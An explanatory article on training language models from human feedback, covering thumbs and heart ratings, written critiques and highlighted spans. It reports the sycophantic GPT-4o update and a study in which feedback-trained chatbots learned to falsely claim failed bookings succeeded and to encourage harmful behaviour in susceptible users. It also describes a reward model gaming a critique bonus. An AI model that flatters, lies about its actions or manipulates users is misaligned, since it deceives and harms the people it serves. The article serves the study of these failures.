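A 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. More than 99.8% of replies still got no heart, so the test can't show whether most users were happier.

The extra goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. If "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points, and the more visible change was a cheerier tone.

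The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The researchers relied on the other two rewards to compensate for these weaknesses, but the share of unsafe replies still rose from 11.4% to almost 13%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs ratings became a public issue when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on April 25, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and the next day began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

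The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) pointed to the thumbs buttons as the apparent source, a simpler explanation than OpenAI's. OpenAI's account describes no test that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

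Adding a reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a model trained on thumbs ratings scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher. With β = 1 and even starting odds, the primary reward alone produces the candid answer 73% of the time. Adding the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.5 lowers that to 65%, and a weight of 2 lowers it to 35%. The outcome depends on the size of both gaps, which no user or rater stated.

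Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But the company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users' ratings favored flattery in training, they would have favored it in the test as well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

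### When a few users reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took the same kind of training much further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct hold many conversations, labeled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, trained the model on these labels with KTO, and repeated the cycle.

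In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight or hotel and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, people asked a therapy chatbot to approve of behavior like theft or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.

Most real people would not reward that encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. The majority's ratings didn't prevent this because a language model can answer different people differently, and the best answer to one user's message doesn't depend on how other users would rate it. A minority is safe from this only if the model can't recognize its members. The model could recognize susceptible users from hints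 of gullibility in their profiles, or from an arbitrary sign such as preferring red to blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful behavior, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

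The researchers designed these scenarios so that harmful behavior would be rewarded. The booking tool always failed, and they call parts of the setup unrealistic. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence of how often it would.

### What a finer scale would not cure

A thumbs up gives the same reward to an answer that saved someone ten minutes as to one that saved a life. A scale with more grades could separate the two if people used it consistently. Asking users to choose the better of two answers would remove the effect of some users rating more strictly than others.

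A finer rating scale would not help the traveler with no flight, because he thinks he has a ticket and would give the lie ten out of ten. Williams and colleagues had simulated users rate replies from 1 to 10, then converted the ratings to thumbs. The harmful replies were already in the top sixteenth on the 1-to-10 scale.

Side-by-side comparisons have the same weakness. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Fortune, guessed that flattering answers probably win these too, and that users come to hate flattery only when it is everywhere. If so, the harm comes from repetition, which a judgment of one reply can't capture. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy may arise when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. A separate labeler has less reason to enjoy praise of someone else's business plan, but also knows less about what that person needs.

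Real conversations offer some support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases that risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's own value judgments, or leading the user to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs up more often than average. Users who leave ratings may be unusual, and a risky conversation may not cause harm. But the study also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

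Researchers disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from human feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a November 2026 paper, concludes that most of it arises earlier, while the model learns from web text and example answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Both can be true, since preference training can amplify sycophancy that it didn't create. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic, half of them score 3 and half score −3, and all other answers score 1. The sycophantic answers average only 0, but with β = 1 their share still rises to 29%, because training weights each answer by e^(r/β), which is much larger for a score of 3 than for a score of 1.

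The natural response is to ask users for their judgment later. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. By August, according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. One such measure is whether people come back, though they may also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first day's replies had 8% higher odds of still being active a week or two later.

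Sharma and colleagues found about 100 cases in which users acted on what Claude had written. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it almost at once, so a later rating could have reflected their regret. Others acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and a later rating couldn't have revealed the problem for most of them because they still believed the theories when the conversation ended.

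## Whether marking the reasons restores what a verdict leaves out

Meta's reward model favored goodbyes because people often left a heart as they ended a conversation. A heart comes without a reason, so the model could only learn what tended to accompany hearts. Comparisons also omit the rater's reason, so a rater may choose an answer because it is accurate, and the reward model may learn to score longer or more polite answers higher.

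Wang and colleagues, in their work on natural-language feedback, describe a judgment as a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy, logic and politeness, with weights that depend on the question. A comparison records only which answer had the higher total, so a Bradley-Terry model must infer the weights from patterns across many pairs. If most winning answers in a dataset are detailed, the model may reward detail even where it is irrelevant.

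### Two explanations of the same votes

Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is both more accurate and longer, and 95% of raters prefer it, as in pair Q. A reward model can reach the correct gap of 2.94 by scoring answers on accuracy alone or on length alone. Both versions predict the 95% vote on every training pair. But given a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one, the accuracy version predicts that 95% of raters will prefer the accurate answer, and the length version predicts 5%. The developer couldn't tell which version they have by collecting more votes or finer grades on the training pairs.

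This problem can arise even when the order, the vote shares and the preference strengths in the data are all correct. But it depends on the two qualities, here accuracy and length, going together. If the accurate answer is the shorter one in a tenth of the pairs, a model that favors longer answers gets those pairs wrong, and training will correct it. Many verdicts can reveal a reason that one verdict omits if the qualities vary separately and the model can detect them. Wang and colleagues give mathematics as a case where detection fails, because a reward model that can't check a solution may learn to favor one that looks detailed.

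### Written critiques as rewards

Generative reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one, so people can inspect their stated reasons. However, developers usually train them with reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, and a bad reason leads to the right verdict about half the time. A judge that finds the real reason in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest will be right 80% of the time. A quarter of its correct verdicts will be based on bad reasons, and training will reward those verdicts as much as the others.

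Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, where raters explained their choices in writing, to check whether models that reached correct verdicts also gave sound critiques. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a reward model with seven billion parameters. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct. The human critique had objected to historical errors in the rejected answer.

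To measure this automatically, they have a language model pick out the decisive arguments in both critiques and count the matches. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that the human also made, and recall is the share of the human's arguments that the model found. Their F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the human gives two arguments and the model gives three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. During training, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, plus a fixed bonus if F1 is above 0.5, which reduces the written critique to another pass/fail label. When the human names a fatal error, only that error counts, so a model that finds it but adds two other arguments has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus.

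About 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, and a second model learned to predict the bonus for the rest. The resulting seven-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict. (They report 64.8% instead of 63.4%, but their separate results average to 63.4%.) Its critiques used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. The bonus also created new ways to game the reward. When they rewarded recall alone, the model listed far too many arguments, and when they rewarded F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same argument.

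A later test casts doubt on how well the method carries over to other models. Li, Wang and colleagues (*EnGRICH*, 2026) repeated the method with 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts and pass/fail critique bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

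The bonus made almost no difference. EnGRICH keeps more of what the critiques contain. One model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and another marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. These marks give a graded reward, and they also guide a new attempt when every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict.

Human reasons don't explain all of the improvement. When Li and colleagues stopped training Gemma's list-writing model after it had learned from the human critiques, average accuracy was 66.7%, lower than with verdicts alone. The further training that raised accuracy used mostly pairs without critiques, and rewarded lists that scored critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. The full method more clearly improved the critiques themselves. Without the graded reward, 26% of Gemma's correct verdicts came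 with unreliable critiques, compared with 17% for the full method.

### From marked words to a target

Highlighting words takes less effort than writing a critique. In the earlier example, a rater marked the last two words of "Take the tablets twice a day with grapefruit juice". Dividing by the number of marks gave "grapefruit" and "juice" a target of 0.5 each, and the other seven words a target of 0.

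Training then compares this target with some measure of how much each word matters to the model. One such measure is attention, the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. Others are attributions, which estimate each word's contribution to the output. The full loss is

loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, name mean absolute error and KL divergence as ways to calculate the explanation loss.

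Suppose the true importance of "grapefruit" is 0.8 and that of "juice" is 0.2, because most juices would be harmless. With KL divergence, a model that has exactly the right weights pays a penalty of

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats

A model that treats the words as equally important incurs no explanation loss, so this loss pulls the correct weights towards an even split.

Leaving out the division doesn't help. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses cross-entropy to compare each attention weight with its target of 0 or 1. Attention weights sum to 1, so two marked words can't both reach their targets, and the loss is still lowest when each word's weight is 0.5.

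More raters might help, because the weights that minimize KL divergence are the average of the raters' targets. If 60% of raters mark only "grapefruit" and 40% mark both words, the average is 0.8 and 0.2, which is exactly right. But if everyone marks the whole phrase, the average stays at 0.5 and 0.5 however many raters there are. Unanimous masks hide the relative importance of words just as unanimous comparisons hide preference strength. Even when masks vary, the share of raters who mark a word needn't match how much the word matters.

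### What the zeros hide

The unmarked words cause a different problem. A rater who has marked enough words to justify the verdict has no reason to mark more, so a 0 can mean either "irrelevant" or "not needed to make the point". "Tablets" is unmarked, but it matters because grapefruit juice is dangerous only with certain drugs. If the true importances are 0.6 for "grapefruit" and 0.2 each for "juice" and "tablets", the penalty for the correct weights rises to 0.37, and training pushes the weight on "tablets" towards zero.

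The boundaries of a mark are also uncertain. Two raters may agree completely about what is wrong and still mark different words. A rater who marks "with grapefruit juice" gives the word "with" a target of one third, while a rater who marks only "grapefruit" gives that word a target of 1.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured how much such errors matter. They used BERT, a small language model, on MultiRC, a reading test in which annotators had marked the sentences needed to judge each answer. BERT was right 68% of the time when it saw the whole passage and 74% when it saw only the marked text. Removing about 40% of the marked words erased this advantage, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm, so wrongly leaving a word out is worse than wrongly including one. Some of the original marks were also harmful. BERT answered 26% of the examples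 wrongly from the marked text alone, and it would have gotten about a quarter of those right with the full passage.

Carton and colleagues then trained models in which one part selects words and another answers from the selection. They tried four changes to ordinary training on masks:

- penalizing missed words more than extra ones;
- selecting whole sentences instead of single words;
- tagging the selected words as important instead of hiding the rest;
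- learning only from masks that had let the model reach the right answer.

The table compares the best combination to both ordinary masks and a BERT model trained only on labels. The FEVER task is to judge whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, and the E-SNLI task is to judge how one sentence bears on the truth of another.

| Dataset | Labels only | Ordinary masks | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
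| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Ordinary masks lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The first three changes make a wrong zero less damaging. On MultiRC, for example, the best model counted errors on marked words five times as heavily, so a word that 30% of raters would mark gets a selection probability of 68%. The fourth change had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because it left fewer masks to learn from. The gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. The best results were picked from up to 72 variants per dataset, so they probably look somewhat better than they are.

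### Gains that depend on the model and the task

Kamp and colleagues tested masks more widely, on four small language models and 14 tasks from six datasets. The tasks included recognizing arguments, sentiment and hate speech. The team trained each model three times with an explanation loss on its last attention layer and three times without.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Of these, consistent gains |
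|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 56 combinations showed a consistent gain. The most promising was BERT recognizing arguments on new topics, where its F1 score rose 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. Topic words are an easy shortcut in that task, and the masks may have kept BERT from relying on them. But the other three models did 3% to 7% worse on the same task with masks.

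Kamp and colleagues had hoped to use the sufficiency of masks to predict where they would help. Sufficiency is the model's probability for the correct label given the full text, minus its probability given only the marked words, so a value near zero means the marked words are enough. With BERT, datasets whose masks were more sufficient tended to benefit more, but with only six datasets the correlation was far from significant. The other models showed little or no such pattern.

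They also compared two ways to combine masks from several people who labeled the same hate speech. Keeping every word anyone had marked improved ModernBERT's score by 22%, and keeping only the words everyone had marked improved it by 14%. They conclude that disputed words are worth including. However, the two versions of the data contain the same texts and labels, so models trained without masks should score about the same on both. Without masks, ModernBERT scored 0.50 on the first version and 0.55 on the second. With masks, it scored about 0.61 and 0.62, so the first version's larger improvement reflects its lower starting score.

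### Explanations that only look better

Marked reasons may be more useful for explaining a classifier's decisions than for improving them. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019), training on sentences that people had marked as reasons raised a movie review classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%, or three more of the 200 test reviews. For reviews that the classifier got right both with and without this training, crowd workers compared the three sentences each version had weighted most heavily. They preferred the sentences from the version trained on marked reasons 43% of the time and those from the other version 20% of the time, and judged the rest equal.

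A convincing explanation can also support a mistake. In the few reviews that both versions got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the mask-trained version tended to highlight sentences supporting its wrong answer, while the other version highlighted more sentences that pointed to the right answer.

Ferreira and colleagues examined whether such explanations reflect what a model actually uses. They trained a sentiment classifier on movie reviews with an explanation loss on its last layer of attention, then checked the result with other attribution methods, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through every layer. In the table, agreement with the mask is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50%. The last column is the average F1 score on four other sets of reviews.

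| Training | Attention agrees with mask | DecompX agrees with mask | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6% | 57.5% | 90.1% |
| Mask applied to last-layer attention | 78.6% | 57.8% | 91.0% |
| Mask enforced through all layers | 63.2% | 81.3% | 88.1% |

In the second row, attention looks far more human, but DecompX shows almost no change in which words the classifier relies on. The model could satisfy the explanation loss in its last layer and still use other words in earlier layers. The small improvement in F1 came largely from fewer bad training runs, so the mask may have helped by stabilizing training rather than by teaching reasons.

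For the third row, Ferreira and colleagues applied the loss to a measure that combines attention from all layers, and required it to match the masks closely. The classifier then relied more on the marked words, but it performed worse both on the kind of reviews it had trained on and on others. They derived the masks from sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so masks that people make directly might work better. Still, a model forced to ignore unmarked words loses any useful information in them.

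### Marking passages in a chatbot's answer

Newer work on language models avoids some of these problems by using the marks to change the answer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong". The chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave a new comparison, with the revised answer treated as the better one.

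The label is still only "better", but the two answers differ mainly in one passage. There are far fewer wrong features for training to credit than when two separately written answers differ in accuracy, length and tone at once. Unmarked passages are the same in both versions, so the method doesn't need to treat them as irrelevant.

Human judges then compared answers from models trained on different kinds of pairs. The table gives the models' Elo ratings.

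| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each edit and the version before it | 1634 |

The rating gap between the last method and ordinary comparisons implies that the last method would win about 73% of the time. Annotators took only 9% longer to choose the better answer and mark passages and reasons than to choose alone, because they had to read both long answers carefully either way. But the ratings rest on 263 judgments, and the last two methods scored too close together to tell which was better. Since full rewrites did nearly as well as single edits, much of the benefit may come from having better answers to learn from. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody measured whether every edit improved the answer,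 or by how much.

CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. The researchers don't interpret this as disagreement, because the instructions didn't ask anyone to mark everything, and one annotator might well endorse another's marks. If so, a mask built from one person's marks would assign zeros to many passages that others consider important. Rewarding a model for matching one person's written critique has a similar weakness, because it penalizes valid reasons that person didn't mention.

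*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, uses human marks directly in the loss. The method divides an agent's work into parts, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request, and uses people's feedback to label each part positive, neutral or negative. A version of KTO then raises the probability of positive parts and lowers that of negative ones. Labeling each part is more precise than labeling a whole session, but every word within a part still gets the same label. If an agent runs nine sensible commands and then deletes the wrong file, a negative label counts against all ten actions.

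Labeling every word by hand would be more precise still, but *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive at scale. It instead estimates how much each word influenced an existing reward model's score and divides the reward accordingly. Using these word-level rewards improved language models' reasoning. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) warns that some related methods rely on a reward model's attention, which may not show what each word contributed, and that others are sensitive to errors in the reward model's scores. Even a perfect division would show only what influenced the reward model's score. If the model had learned to reward length where raters cared about accuracy, the extra words would receive the reward.
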